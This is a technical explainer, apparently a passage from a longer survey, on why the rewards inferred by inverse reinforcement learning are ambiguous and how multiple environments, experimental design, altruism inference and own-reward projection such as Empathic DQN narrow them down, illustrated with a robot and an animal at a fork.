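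The terms with v in Cao and colleagues' formula are potential shaping again, with a potential of −v. Shaping therefore accounts for all the ambiguity in a softmax agent's rewards when they depend on the state and the action. The rewards of an agent that never errs are ambiguous in other ways too.

Nothing follows the choice at the fork, so with λ = 1 the formula there reduces to f = log π + v. An animal with reward B or C takes the cushion with probability 0.881, whose logarithm is −0.127, and the charger with probability 0.119, whose logarithm is −2.127. Each choice of v gives a reward that fits:

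| Value of being at the fork (v) | Charger | Cushion | What the animal would be like |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.127 | 10 | 12 | Delighted with either place |
| 2.127 | 0 | 2 | Reward B: enjoys the cushion |
| 0 | −2.127 | −0.127 | Slightly dislikes the cushion |
| −2.873 | −5 | −3 | Reward C: chooses the lesser evil |

Every visit has the same probability under all four rewards, so even after a million visits to this fork, the robot's odds between B and C would still equal its prior odds. Watching the same agent in a sufficiently different environment can help the robot tell them apart.

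Economists recognised this problem earlier. Kang credits the classical result to Magnac and Thesmar, whose 2002 work recovers the reward by using an anchor action, which is an action in each state whose reward the researcher fixes in advance. This supplies the one missing number per state. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* suggests using domain knowledge to choose the anchor, for example by giving an outside option a reward of zero. This is often sensible when the outside option is a shopper leaving without buying anything. At the fork, anchoring the charger at 0 produces reward B and anchoring it at −5 produces reward C. The choice of anchor therefore determines whether the researcher concludes that the animal is enjoying itself, and careful estimation afterwards cannot correct a wrong choice.

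Rewards that depend on where an action leads can differ in one more way without changing behaviour. Suppose the floor is slippery, so that the animal reaches the cushion nine times in ten and otherwise lands in a puddle. Its choice of branch depends only on the average reward. That average is 1.8 if the cushion is worth 2 and the puddle 0, and it is also 1.8 if the cushion is worth 3 and the puddle −9. An animal that doesn't mind the puddle therefore behaves exactly like one that hates it and likes the cushion a little more.

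### When nobody knows how the agent decides

All of this assumes that the observer knows how the agent turns its reward into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) dropped that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They use the term "planner" for the rule that takes an agent's reward function and produces a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill, biases and bad habits. To explain the agent's behaviour, the observer has to find a planner and a reward that together produce it.

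Without limits on the planner, every reward fits every policy. It is enough to pair the reward with a planner that ignores it and always produces the observed behaviour. Three simple explanations of an animal that always takes the cushion show how much is at stake:

| How the animal decides | Reward for charger | Reward for cushion |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes whatever has the highest reward | 0 | 1 |
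| Anti-rational: takes whatever has the lowest reward | 0 | −1 |
| Rule-follower: takes the cushion whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 |

A robot that removed the cushion would harm the rational animal, help the anti-rational one and make no difference to the rule-follower. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem from Everitt and colleagues (2017) to show that, whatever policy an observer follows on the agent's behalf, some reward makes the loss at least half the worst possible loss. At the fork, with rewards between −1 and 1, the worst possible loss is 2, from delivering a −1 when a 1 was available. A robot that picked the animal's branch by tossing a coin could limit the loss to 1, and no other way of choosing would guarantee a smaller loss.

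A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Results of this kind in learning theory usually disappear once the learner favours simple hypotheses, and Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to argue that this one doesn't. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out both planner and reward. Their argument runs as follows:

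1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward that fit can obtain the policy by applying one to the other. This takes very little extra code, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. A few lines of code turn the policy into any of the three explanations in the table. For the rule-follower, the program stores the policy as the planner and sets the reward to zero. These explanations are therefore about as simple as an explanation can be.
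3. Reversing the sign of the reward, and making the planner seek what it used to avoid, takes only a few more instructions. Every explanation therefore has an opposite that is about equally simple.
4. The explanation that people would find reasonable is more complex than the three in the table.

The first three steps are mathematical results that hold given a reasonable programming language. The language has to be reasonable because someone could invent one in which the correct explanation is the single character "0". Armstrong and Mindermann offer the fourth step as a conjecture and support it with evidence about people. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A planner that fits human behaviour has to include many such details and keep them separate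 from what people want. People also disagree about what is rational. In another study, American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. So the reasonable explanation seems to contain much information that isn't in the policy.

They add that thinkers have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without finding one, which is suggestive at most. But the argument doesn't depend on the conjecture. Even if the reasonable explanation were the simplest, by the third step its opposite would be almost as simple, so an observer who preferred simple explanations still couldn't tell whether a person seeks something or dreads it.

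New environments don't necessarily help either, which distinguishes this problem from the ordinary ambiguity of rewards. An anti-rational agent with reward −R will still do exactly what a rational agent with reward R does if we move the cushion, add a door or lengthen the corridor.

People nevertheless judge each other's wishes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions and argue that observation alone can't supply them. Some seem safe, such as ruling out anti-rational animals, which reliably seek out what they hate, because evolution is unlikely to produce them. But the observer must already know this about evolution, and it helps much less with an agent that came about in some other way. It also doesn't settle smaller questions,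 such as whether an animal returns to the cushion from habit or from pleasure.

### A slightly wrong model of the agent

In practice, observers usually have a roughly correct idea of how an agent decides. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) analyses how much error the standard models tolerate. The assumption that the agent always acts optimally tolerates none, while softmax tolerates much more. If an agent tries every action sometimes and takes the best one most often, an observer who assumes softmax will still infer a reward with the right best policy, even if the agent's mistakes follow a very different pattern. To get the ranking of all policies right, though, the observer's model must be correct in everything except the value of β.

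The condition that the best action is also the most frequent can easily fail. Suppose the animal prefers the cushion but has a habit of turning right, which takes it to the charger 70 percent of the time. Under the softmax model, the robot would infer that the animal values the charger more than the cushion by ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85. More observations would only make the robot more confident in this mistake.

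Other mistakes have similar effects. If the robot didn't notice that the door to the charger was shut, it will read the animal's steady trips to the cushion as a strong preference. Freedman and colleagues found in 2020 that being wrong about an agent's options can be catastrophic for the inferred reward. Most IRL methods also assume that an agent discounts each further step by the same factor, whereas many behavioural studies suggest that people discount steeply at first and then more gradually.

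Skalse and Abate proved in 2022 that an observer with the wrong discount factor or the wrong transition probabilities loses the guarantee altogether. Their 2024 paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, shows that values close to the truth do not always give a similar ranking of policies, although Skalse and Abate had presumed in 2022 that they would. The paper measures the difference between two rewards on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies alike, to 1, where they rank them in reverse. If the discount factor or the transition probabilities are wrong by any amount, however small, no guarantee better than 0.5 is possible. This is a practical worry for the discount factor, because published estimates of how fast people discount the future differ widely.

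Potential shaping explains how such a small error can matter so much. If the fork has a potential of 5,000 instead of 5, arriving there brings 4,500, the charger is worth −5,000 and the cushion −4,998. With γ = 0.9, the trip to the cushion is still worth 1.8, so this reward explains the animal's behaviour as well as B does. With γ = 0.901, the trip is worth 4,500 − 0.901 × 4,998, or −3.2, and the animal should stay in the corridor. A small error in the chance of slipping on the floor can have the same effect. Rewards of 102 for the cushion and −900 for the puddle average 1.8 if the animal slips 10 percent of the time, and −8.2 if it slips 11 percent.

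Small errors in the observed behaviour can be just as damaging. Under softmax with β = 1, an animal takes the cushion with probability 0.5025 if it prefers the cushion by 0.01, and with probability 0.4975 if it prefers the charger by 0.01. An observer would need about 160,000 visits to separate either probability from 0.5 by two standard errors. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that, for softmax and similar models, an arbitrarily small error in the policy can lead to a reward that ranks policies almost in reverse.

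Neither of these two animals cares much, but an animal that prefers the cushion by 100 and chooses with β = 0.0001 also takes it with probability 0.5025. Since the observer doesn't know β, near-random behaviour may come from an agent that is almost indifferent, or from one that cares a great deal and is very bad at choosing.

These theorems describe worst cases. The rewards that cause the problems in the fork and floor examples contain enormous gains and losses that almost cancel, and few people would attribute such a reward to an animal. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the candidate rewards might avoid some of these problems, as long as the true reward stays among the candidates. Experiments are also somewhat more encouraging. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites work by Chan and colleagues (2021), who confirmed that a wrong model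 of human biases can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but also found that a better model can reduce them. The theorems rule out a general guarantee that a nearly right model gives a nearly right reward, but they don't establish how often the worst cases occur with ordinary agents.

### Harmless for copying, but not for welfare

If an agent follows softmax, every reward that explains its behaviour ranks all the policies in that environment exactly as its true reward does. *Partial Identifiability* proves this and calls the remaining ambiguity unproblematic, provided that the model of the agent is right and the environment stays the same.

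*Efficient Inference* shows that an observer can also compute correctly how much better one policy is than another by using the logarithm of the policy as a stand-in for the reward. At the fork, always taking the cushion beats always taking the charger by 2 under reward B, reward C and the stand-in. As with copying, the observer can recommend a branch to the animal without knowing its true reward. However, the stand-in reveals little about the animal beyond its policy, because Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that searching among rewards of this form is equivalent to fitting the policy directly, without IRL.

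The reply is weaker for an agent that never errs, because the rewards that fit its behaviour need only agree on the best policy. In the corridor with three branches, the observer would know to offer the animal the cushion, but not whether to offer the charger or the heater once the cushion was gone.

The ambiguity matters for judging how well off the animal is, even if the animal follows softmax perfectly and nothing in the environment changes. The guarantee covers comparisons between policies from the same starting state, whichever state that is, but not comparisons between starting states. Potential shaping changes the total reward by −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every policy but can differ from state to state. Leading the animal to the fork or leaving it where it is means choosing between starting states, so the right choice depends on whether the animal has reward B or C.

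A robot designed to help whichever of two animals was worse off would face the same difficulty. If one had reward B and the other reward C, their records at the fork would look alike, and the robot could only guess which one to help.

The unknown scale of the rewards also matters when the robot has to weigh the animal's reward against its own. Armstrong and Mindermann describe rescaling a reward as unproblematic because it leaves the agent's order of preference unchanged, which is true for an agent choosing on its own behalf. But suppose the robot counts both rewards equally and would lose 3 by giving up the cushion. If the animal chooses with β = 1 and gains 2 from having the cushion instead of the charger, the robot should keep it. If the animal chooses with β = 0.1 and gains 20, the robot should give it up. The animal takes the cushion 88 times in 100 in both cases, so the robot can't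 tell from these choices which case it is in.

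## What further observations narrow down the reward?

A million more visits to the fork would leave the robot's odds between rewards B and C where they started, but opening a door could shift them in a single visit. Suppose the door leads out of the corridor. With β = 1, softmax choice gives these chances that the animal leaves:

| Reward | Charger | Cushion | Exit | Chance of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
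| B | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.11 |
| C | −5 | −3 | 0 | 0.95 |
| C, if it is bad outside too | −5 | −3 | −5 | 0.11 |

If leaving is worth 0, seeing the animal leave once favours C over B by about 9 to 1. Seeing it stay favours B over C by about 17 to 1, whichever branch it takes.

In the last row, an animal that dislikes everything, including the outside, leaves exactly as often as one that enjoys the cushion. The robot can tell B from C only because it assumes the exit is worth 0, and it can't test that assumption however many departures it observes.

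For some decisions, the robot doesn't need to know how much being outside is worth to the animal. Suppose the door leads back to where the animal would have been if the robot had never brought it. The animal then chooses between a visit and no visit, which is the comparison the robot needs to decide whether to bring it again. An experiment is useful when it offers the agent the same comparison the observer must later decide on. If the robot wanted to know which of two animals was worse off, the door would help only if being outside was worth the same to both.

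### Two environments or two discount factors

Cao and colleagues proved that watching softmax agents with the same reward can determine that reward up to a constant if the agents act under two sufficiently different sets of transition probabilities or have two different discount factors. Opening a door, for example, changes the transition probabilities.

The proof builds on their formula for a single environment, in which the policy determines the reward once someone has chosen a value v(s) for each state. In two environments the formula must give the same reward twice. Setting the two versions equal, with β = 1, gives

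v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s′)] − v₂(s) + γ₂E₂[v₂(s′)] = log π₂(a | s) − log π₁(a | s).

The observer can learn the right-hand side from behaviour. The unknowns are the values on the left, two for each state, and each action in each state gives one equation. If the equations differ enough, they determine the values up to a constant, and the values determine the reward.

Changing the discount factor helps narrow down the reward because it changes how much an agent cares about what comes later. For example, one animal has reward B and sets out for the fork to get the cushion, while another gets 4.5 for arriving at the fork and then −3 for taking the cushion. At γ = 0.9 the trip is worth 1.8 to both, and each sets out 86 percent of the time if staying put is worth 0. At γ = 0.5 the trip is worth 1 to the first animal and 3 to the second, so the first sets out less often, 73 percent of the time, and the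 second more often, 95 percent. But an observer can rarely make an agent less patient, and finding two agents that differ only in patience is not much easier.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned Cao and colleagues' condition into one that an observer can check. The observer puts the coefficients of the equations into a matrix and computes its rank, which is the number of independent equations. With *n* states there are 2*n* unknown values. The constant is always unknown, so the observer can recover the rest of the reward if and only if the rank is 2*n* − 1. If the second environment is a copy of the first, the rank is only *n*, which leaves one free number for every state, just as a single environment does.

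Modest differences between environments can be enough to identify the reward. In one test, Rolland and colleagues used a grid of 100 squares in which moves went astray 40 percent of the time in one environment and 20 percent in the other. The rank condition held, and they recovered the reward up to a constant. The condition also held when they kept the dynamics the same and varied only the discount factor.

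The theorem requires the reward to depend only on the state and the action. If the reward can also depend on where an action leads, the ambiguity from potential shaping remains however the dynamics change. The third row of the table at the start of this section is an example, since it subtracts 5 from reward B for leaving the fork by any route.

Some parts of a reward can't be identified, however many environments the observer tries. Rolland and colleagues proved that the reward is never identifiable if part of the state, such as the weather, changes regardless of what the agent does. An animal that hates the cold but can't escape it behaves exactly like one that doesn't mind it. This is a serious limitation for an observer who cares about the animal's welfare, because the things an agent can't escape may matter most to it.

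It is sometimes possible to predict an agent's behavior in a new environment without identifying its reward. Rolland and colleagues watched experts in a grid under four different wind patterns. They couldn't recover the reward, but they could compute the best policy for any other wind pattern. In general, an estimated reward can be used to compute the best policy in a new environment if watching an expert there would not narrow down the reward any further.

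Knowing which features the reward depends on also helps. Rolland and colleagues tested a standard model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies randomly. The model has 400 states, and full recovery of the reward required a rank of 799, but the rank was 552. Once they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of the firm's output, capital and investment, they recovered the weights exactly.

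### Letting the observer choose the environments

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked how much an observer could learn by designing the environments. Their agent always takes the best action, and its rewards depend only on the state. No experiment can reveal the zero point or the unit of such a reward, which Amin and Singh compare to the choice between dollars and cents. They showed that an experimenter with complete control over the dynamics can remove all other ambiguity, in two stages:

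1. The experimenter puts the states in pairs and lets the agent either stay in one or move to the other. Each round halves the number of candidates for the best state. A second tournament finds the worst.
2. In every other state, the agent chooses between staying there and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability *p* and otherwise to the best. The experimenter adjusts *p* until the agent is close to indifferent.

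For an animal with reward C and an exit worth 0, the exit is best and the charger worst. The animal is indifferent between the cushion and a gamble with a 60 percent chance of the charger and a 40 percent chance of the exit, so the cushion lies 40 percent of the way from worst to best. Testing all the states at once keeps the number of experiments small. With 64 states, the experimenter can find the best state in six rounds and the worst in six more, then place each of the others to within 1 percent of the range in another seven.

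Few observers have that much control. In a more realistic test, Amin and Singh's experimenter could only build walls in a grid of 100 squares. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. A greedy algorithm chose each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining candidate rewards as possible, assuming the agent responded in the least informative way. After 25 mazes, its largest error on any square averaged 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two random methods of choosing mazes. With a single maze, the lowest average was above 5. Most of the improvement therefore came from using many mazes, though choosing them well reduced the error further. These figures assume that the experimenter sees what the agent would do in every square of every maze.

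Ruling out as many rewards as possible may waste effort on differences that never affect a decision. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the environment in which the observer's current estimate would do worst:

max over environments of the min over policies of E[ best possible value − value of the policy ],

where the expectation runs over the candidate rewards, weighted by their current probabilities. Suppose the robot gives B and C even odds. Without a door, always taking the cushion is best under both rewards, so the expected loss is 0 and there is nothing worth learning. With the door open, always leaving loses 2 under B and nothing under C, an average of 1, while always taking the cushion loses 3 under C, an average of 1.5. The robot can't get its expected loss below 1, so the rule tells it to open the door.

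Villin and colleagues, whose method did best in the transfer tests described earlier, added guarantees to this kind of approach. Their learner first watches the expert in each available environment in turn, because it needs a rough estimate of the reward to tell which environments are informative. It then repeatedly picks the environment that should reveal most about what is still uncertain. As the number of rounds *n* grows, the worst loss from using the learned reward in any of the available environments shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*n*, however many environments there are. In their experiments, the method needed as few as a fifth of the demonstrations that other methods needed to learn an equally transferable reward. The guarantee assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the learner uses the correct β, and an extra error remains if β is wrong.

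More data can't always make up for a poor choice of environment. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example with two small grids that share features but have different layouts. A reward learned in the first grid also works in the second, but a reward learned only in the second, even from unlimited feedback, can fail in the first.

### When agents care about one another

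Other agents add a new ambiguity. If an animal leaves the cushion to a companion, it may not want the cushion, or it may care about the companion. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, try to separate these explanations. They assume that agent *i* acts on an effective reward,

Rᵢ = rᵢ + λᵢ × (the average of the other agents' own rewards),

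where rᵢ is the agent's own reward and λᵢ is its altruism level. A selfish agent has a level of 0. An agent at 1 gives the others' average reward as much weight as its own, and an agent at −1 wants to harm them as much as it wants to benefit itself.

Suppose two animals share a room with one cushion, and the first animal decides whether to take it or leave it to its companion. With β = 1, these three animals are indistinguishable if the only companion they ever meet would gain 2 from the cushion:

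| First animal | Own reward for the cushion | Altruism level | Takes it if the companion would gain 2 | Takes it if the companion would gain 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | 2 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Selfish | 1 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Spiteful | 0 | −0.5 | 0.73 | 0.95 |

An observation with a second companion, who would gain 6, distinguishes them. In the example, the companions' gains are given, but Villin and Dimitrakakis have to infer everyone's rewards together.

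They prove that an observer who watches a single group can't distinguish each agent's own reward from versions changed by potential shaping, even knowing all the altruism levels. An agent's companions are part of its environment, so moving it to a different group changes the dynamics it faces. If the observer watches every agent in two groups, and the groups differ enough to pass a rank condition like Rolland and colleagues', the observer can recover the altruism levels exactly and each agent's own reward up to a constant. One more agent than the size of a group is enough to form three groups in which every agent appears at least twice.

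The proof assumes that all agents choose with the same known consistency, β, which puts their rewards on a common scale. Suppose a selfish companion's rewards are actually twice as large as the observer thinks, and its β is half as large. Its behaviour would look the same, but the observer would estimate the first animal's altruism level at twice its true value.

Villin and Dimitrakakis offer two Bayesian methods, which use the demonstrations to update a prior. For each candidate set of rewards, the direct method computes how the agents would behave together if each made softmax choices in response to the others, then checks how well this predicts the demonstrations. This is slow because it requires finding a new equilibrium for every candidate. The policy-first method infers which policies the agents probably follow, then favours rewards under which those policies are nearly optimal. It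 measures this either by the most that any agent could gain by changing its policy or by how far any agent's policy lies from a softmax response to the others. The second measure takes much less computation.

The first test of the methods used random three-player games with 512 states, with players drawn from a pool of four agents. Each method received 200 recordings of 1,000 steps. Random guessing would give an altruism error of 1.

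| Method | Altruism error, four groups | Altruism error, one group |
|---|---|---|
| Policy-first, distance from softmax response | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| Policy-first, gain from changing policy | 0.392 | 1.431 |
| Direct | 0.040 | 0.059 |
| Multi-agent Q-learning | not tested | 0.855 |
| Multi-agent adversarial IRL | not tested | 3.313 |

With the same total amount of data, demonstrations from varied groups improved the results of all three versions of the Bayesian methods. For the best version, they also cut the error in the estimates of the agents' own rewards to about a seventh. The direct method did surprisingly well with one group, but the demonstrations came from the kind of equilibrium it assumes. It was less reliable in four-player games, where its results got worse with more data. The two comparison methods could learn from only one group, so their poor results are partly due to less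 varied data.

### When intended kindness does harm

The second test used a simulated kitchen based on the video game *Overcooked*. The kitchen has three chefs, two of whom work each shift. One chef gets a reward for delivering meals, one for cooking and one for both. All are either selfish or slightly spiteful, with altruism levels between −0.25 and 0. After inferring the chefs' rewards from 1,000 recordings, Villin and Dimitrakakis replaced one chef with an AI partner. They varied its altruism level from −8 to 8 and compared it with a partner that was given the true rewards.

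| Method | Error in altruism levels | Error in own rewards | Error in how well the human-role chef did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy-first, three pairs of chefs | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.025 |
| Policy-first, one pair | 0.076 | 0.225 | 0.330 |
| Multi-agent Q-learning, one pair | 0.080 | 0.330 | 0.450 |
| Copying the recorded behaviour | none | none | 0.548 |

With three pairs, the AI partner behaved almost exactly as intended at every altruism level, although it had learned only from chefs who never helped each other out of altruism. With multi-agent Q-learning, raising the partner's altruism level didn't make the other chef better off and sometimes left that chef worse off.

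*Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations* (Haynam, Khoja and colleagues, 2025) had introduced that method. It averages over the other agents' likely actions, then infers each agent's reward almost as if that agent were alone. In the paper's own tests, it often did two to five times better than earlier methods on measures that included the total reward the trained agents collected. A method can score well on total reward without separating what an agent wants for itself from what it wants for others. The policy-first method also did much worse with only one pair of chefs, so much of the danger comes from the lack of variety in the data.

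In the cushion example, a robot can do harm by trying to help the spiteful animal. A robot that has seen this animal only with the first companion, and assumes the animal is selfish, concludes that the cushion is worth 1 to the animal. If the robot then makes sure the animal gets the cushion, the animal's own reward is 0 and the companion loses 2. Giving more weight to the animal's estimated reward gives the robot more reason to repeat the mistake.

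Villin and Dimitrakakis tested only simulated agents, and their model assumes that each agent is equally altruistic towards everyone and that the agents already know one another's rewards. They point out that if the agents didn't know these rewards, their behaviour would change as they got to know each other. The model therefore fits agents with a long shared history better than it fits a robot and an animal that have just met.

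### Rewards that are good enough for strategy

*MA-UITD* (2026) notes that in games where interests partly conflict, demonstrations don't determine the rewards without further assumptions. Purely competitive games are easier because one player's gain is the other's loss. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) gives rank conditions for recovering the rewards in such games. When these conditions fail, it finds the whole set of rewards that fit the demonstrations. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) estimates the players' rationality as well as their rewards, but it fixes the overall size of the reward weights in advance, so the estimate can't show how much the players care.

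*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) sets a less demanding goal, which is to learn a follower's reward only well enough for a leader to choose its own policy. The leader commits to a policy, and the follower responds by softmax choice. In one example, a ranger plans patrols against poachers.

Watching the follower respond to one fixed policy may not achieve even this. Suppose a poacher gains 4 at an unguarded waterhole, loses 4 if a patrol is there, and gets 0 by staying at home. If the ranger patrols the waterhole on half of all nights, a trip is worth 0 on average, and the poacher goes half the time. A second poacher, who neither gains from the waterhole nor loses from meeting a patrol, would also go half the time. If the ranger cuts patrols to one night in ten, a trip is worth 3.2 to the first poacher, who now goes 96 percent of the time, while the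 second still goes half the time. Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games no amount of data from a single leader policy can guarantee a good strategy.

In their solution, the leader deliberately varies its policy. After a warm-up, the algorithm repeatedly chooses the policy whose response should be most informative given what it has already learned. The leader's loss from using the estimate then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of interactions after the warm-up. No method can improve on that rate in the hardest games, so cutting the loss to a tenth can take a hundred times as many interactions. In a simulated anti-poaching task, the algorithm roughly matched or beat every alternative, including some that learned from players already at equilibrium. The theory covers only single-move games, and the warm-up it requires can be very long.

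A reward estimate that is good enough for choosing the leader's strategy may still reveal little about the follower's welfare. Adding an amount that depends only on the leader's actions to the follower's reward doesn't change how the follower responds. For example, a poacher might dread every night with a patrol out, even when safe at home. The ranger couldn't learn this from the poacher's choices, and doesn't need to know it to plan patrols. But a robot that wants to treat an animal well may need to know whether the animal minds having it around. To find out, it would have to let the animal choose between a room with the robot and a room without it.

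### What the observer needs to know already

Nearly all these results assume that the observer knows the dynamics. Cao and colleagues point out that the observer can estimate them from a long enough record, but small errors matter when two environments are nearly alike. Rolland and colleagues use a singular value of the estimated matrix to measure how close the equations are to being redundant. It is near zero when the environments hardly differ. With four actions and γ = 0.9, this singular value must be more than about 2.5 times the error in the estimated transition matrices before the observer can be sure that the rank condition holds for the true dynamics.

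The agent has to know the dynamics too. If the animal hasn't noticed that the door is open, it will stay, and the robot will wrongly count this as strong evidence for reward B.

Rewards also have to stay the same from one setting to the next. An animal that has grown tired of the cushion may start to leave it, and the robot would take this as evidence that the animal had always disliked the cushion. If the observer watches different agents in different environments, the agents must all have the same reward, which is hard to justify for a kind of agent that nobody has studied.

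Finally, the observer needs varied settings. Rolland and colleagues suggest that one agent in one changing environment could be enough, provided that the agent adapts to each change and its reward stays fixed. This suits economics, where conditions change constantly and records go back years. A robot that meets an animal once, in one corridor, may have time to open a door and see how the animal responds, but it can't test the animal in 25 mazes.

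## Can an agent begin by assuming that others share its rewards?

IRL infers rewards from behaviour, so the robot learns nothing from opening a door until the animal responds. But the robot may have to decide immediately whether to take the charger or leave it for the animal.

One answer is own-reward projection: the robot estimates the animal's reward as what it would itself receive in the animal's place. As a formula,

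estimated R_animal(s, a) = R_robot(swap(s), a),

where swap(s) is the situation *s* with the two agents' places exchanged. At the fork, this gives reward A, with 2 for the charger and 0 for the cushion.

Projection also fixes the zero point and scale of the animal's reward, which the animal's choices don't determine, so the robot can weigh the estimated reward directly against its own. But the estimate is based on the robot's own reward and contains no evidence about the animal. If the animal has reward C, the robot may bring it to the fork intending to help and leave it worse off.

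### Simulation theory

Philosophers and psychologists have long debated whether people understand each other in this way. According to simulation theory, a person works out what someone else thinks or wants mainly by using their own mind as a model of the other person's. For example, a chess player can guess an opponent's next move by imagining playing the other side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) dates the modern theory to two 1986 papers, by Robert Gordon and Jane Heal, and names Alvin Goldman as an influential early defender. The rival view is that people rely on mostly unconscious knowledge about how minds work. Most researchers now think that people do both.

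Simulation theorists hold that people start by attributing their own states to others and adjust when they notice a relevant difference in the situation or the person. Someone who finds candidate A the obvious choice will expect an acquaintance to vote for A too, until they remember the acquaintance saying things that suggest otherwise. They then have to imagine the acquaintance's choice while setting aside their own preferences, which takes effort. The theory therefore predicts egocentric errors, and people do make them. For example, people tend to assume that others know what they themselves know.

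Experiments suggest that people use themselves as a starting point for predicting some agents but not others. *Prior preferences beneficially influence social and non-social learning* (2017) cites earlier findings that people overestimate how far others share their preferences, and that this effect can fade as they see more evidence. In *Deciding to simulate*, Stuchlý, Bavard and Gluth (2026) changed how people judged risks by getting them used to either high or low probabilities, then asked them to predict the choices of three agents. The change carried over into predictions about the agent with an average attitude to risk and the risk-averse agent, but not the risk-seeking one. One explanation is that people stop projecting their own attitudes onto an agent that seems too different from them.

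In 1987 the philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that simulation is a form of theorising. If he imagined being a suspension bridge in a high wind, what he imagined would depend on what he knew about physics, and he saw no reason why imagining being another person should be different. Heal and Goldman replied that people need a theory to simulate a bridge because they are nothing like one, whereas two people are similar enough for one mind to serve as a model of the other. This reply works well for people but gives little support to projection onto a new kind of agent. An observer needs more prior knowledge to simulate an agent that resembles it less, and it has very little when the two first meet.

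### Projecting a way of acting

*Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu, Denton and colleagues, 2018) cites Gordon's and Goldman's work and builds a version of this idea into learning agents. In its method, Self Other-Modeling, each agent has a neural network that takes in the game state, the agent's own goal and its guess at the other player's goal, and produces a probability for each action. To improve the guess, the agent runs the same network from the other player's position and adjusts the guess, usually ten times per move, so that the network assigns a higher probability to the player's last action.

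The agent assumes that the other player pursues goals in the same way it does, but not that they share the same goals. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, it assumes that the other player has the same planner, which avoids the problem they describe as long as the assumption is true. The agent still has to see at least one action before it can infer anything about the other player's goals.

Raileanu and colleagues tested Self Other-Modeling in three games. In the first, two partners collected coins on a small grid. Each had a secret colour, and both gained from coins of either partner's colour but lost from coins of a third colour. Self Other-Modeling agents picked up clearly more of their partner's coins than of the harmful ones, while agents trained by three other methods picked up equal numbers of both. In the second game, two players competed for ingredients, with only enough for one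 of them to finish a recipe. The Self Other-Modeling agent beat agents trained by the other methods about 75 to 80 percent of the time.

The advantage was smaller in the third game, where one player had to hold a door open while the other went through. An agent could use its own policy to model its partner only after it had learned to play both roles. Across the three games, the agents settled on the right goal in roughly 60 to 80 percent of episodes.

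In the recipe game, the agent used what it inferred to beat its opponent, so putting oneself in another's place needn't involve kindness. The games also favoured projection, because all the players had learned the same game and drew their goals from the same short list. Raileanu and colleagues left to future work the case where players differ from the agent modelling them.

### How Empathic DQN works

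In *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019) had an agent assume that others share its rewards. They were concerned about side effects. For example, a designer who rewards a robot for cleaning a room may not think to specify that it shouldn't vacuum the cat. The researchers hoped that a robot that had learned what hurts it could avoid hurting others in the same way, in the spirit of the golden rule.

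Their program, Empathic DQN, extends the deep Q-network (DQN), a standard method in which a neural network learns to estimate Q(s, a). It has two networks. The ordinary one, Q, estimates how good each action is for the robot. The empathic one, Q_emp, also takes account of the other agent, and the robot acts on it. At each time step:

1. The robot takes the action with the highest Q_emp, apart from some random actions for exploration.
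2. It receives a reward *r* and observes the next state s′.
3. The program computes the usual target, y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over the next actions a′, and adjusts Q towards it.
4. It constructs swap(s′), in which the robot and the other agent have changed places.
5. It takes the best value that Q gives the robot in that position. Discounted, this is γ max Q(swap(s′), a′), a surrogate for the other agent's value.
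6. It adjusts Q_emp towards a weighted average of the two:

σ y + (1 − σ) γ max Q(swap(s′), a′).

Here σ is the selfishness weight, written β in the original paper. At σ = 1 the robot behaves like an ordinary DQN, and at σ = 0 it considers only its estimate of the other agent's value. The program makes these adjustments using random batches of stored experience.

Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for every step it keeps working, γ is 0.9, and it can hurt a cat by moving onto it from above. Standing above the cat is worth 9 to the robot, because from there it could remove the only danger in the room. Being underneath, in the cat's place, would be worth only 4. If the robot walks away, its own position and the cat's are each worth 8 to it.

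| Move | Usual target, y | Surrogate value | Target at σ = 1 | Target at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move above the cat | 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1 | 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 | 9.1 | 6.35 |
| Walk away | 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2 | 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 | 8.2 | 7.7 |

The selfish robot moves above the cat, and the robot that weighs both equally walks away. The choice changes at σ = 0.8. The value 4 comes from what the robot has learned about being underneath a cat, and neither robot has been told that hurting cats is bad.

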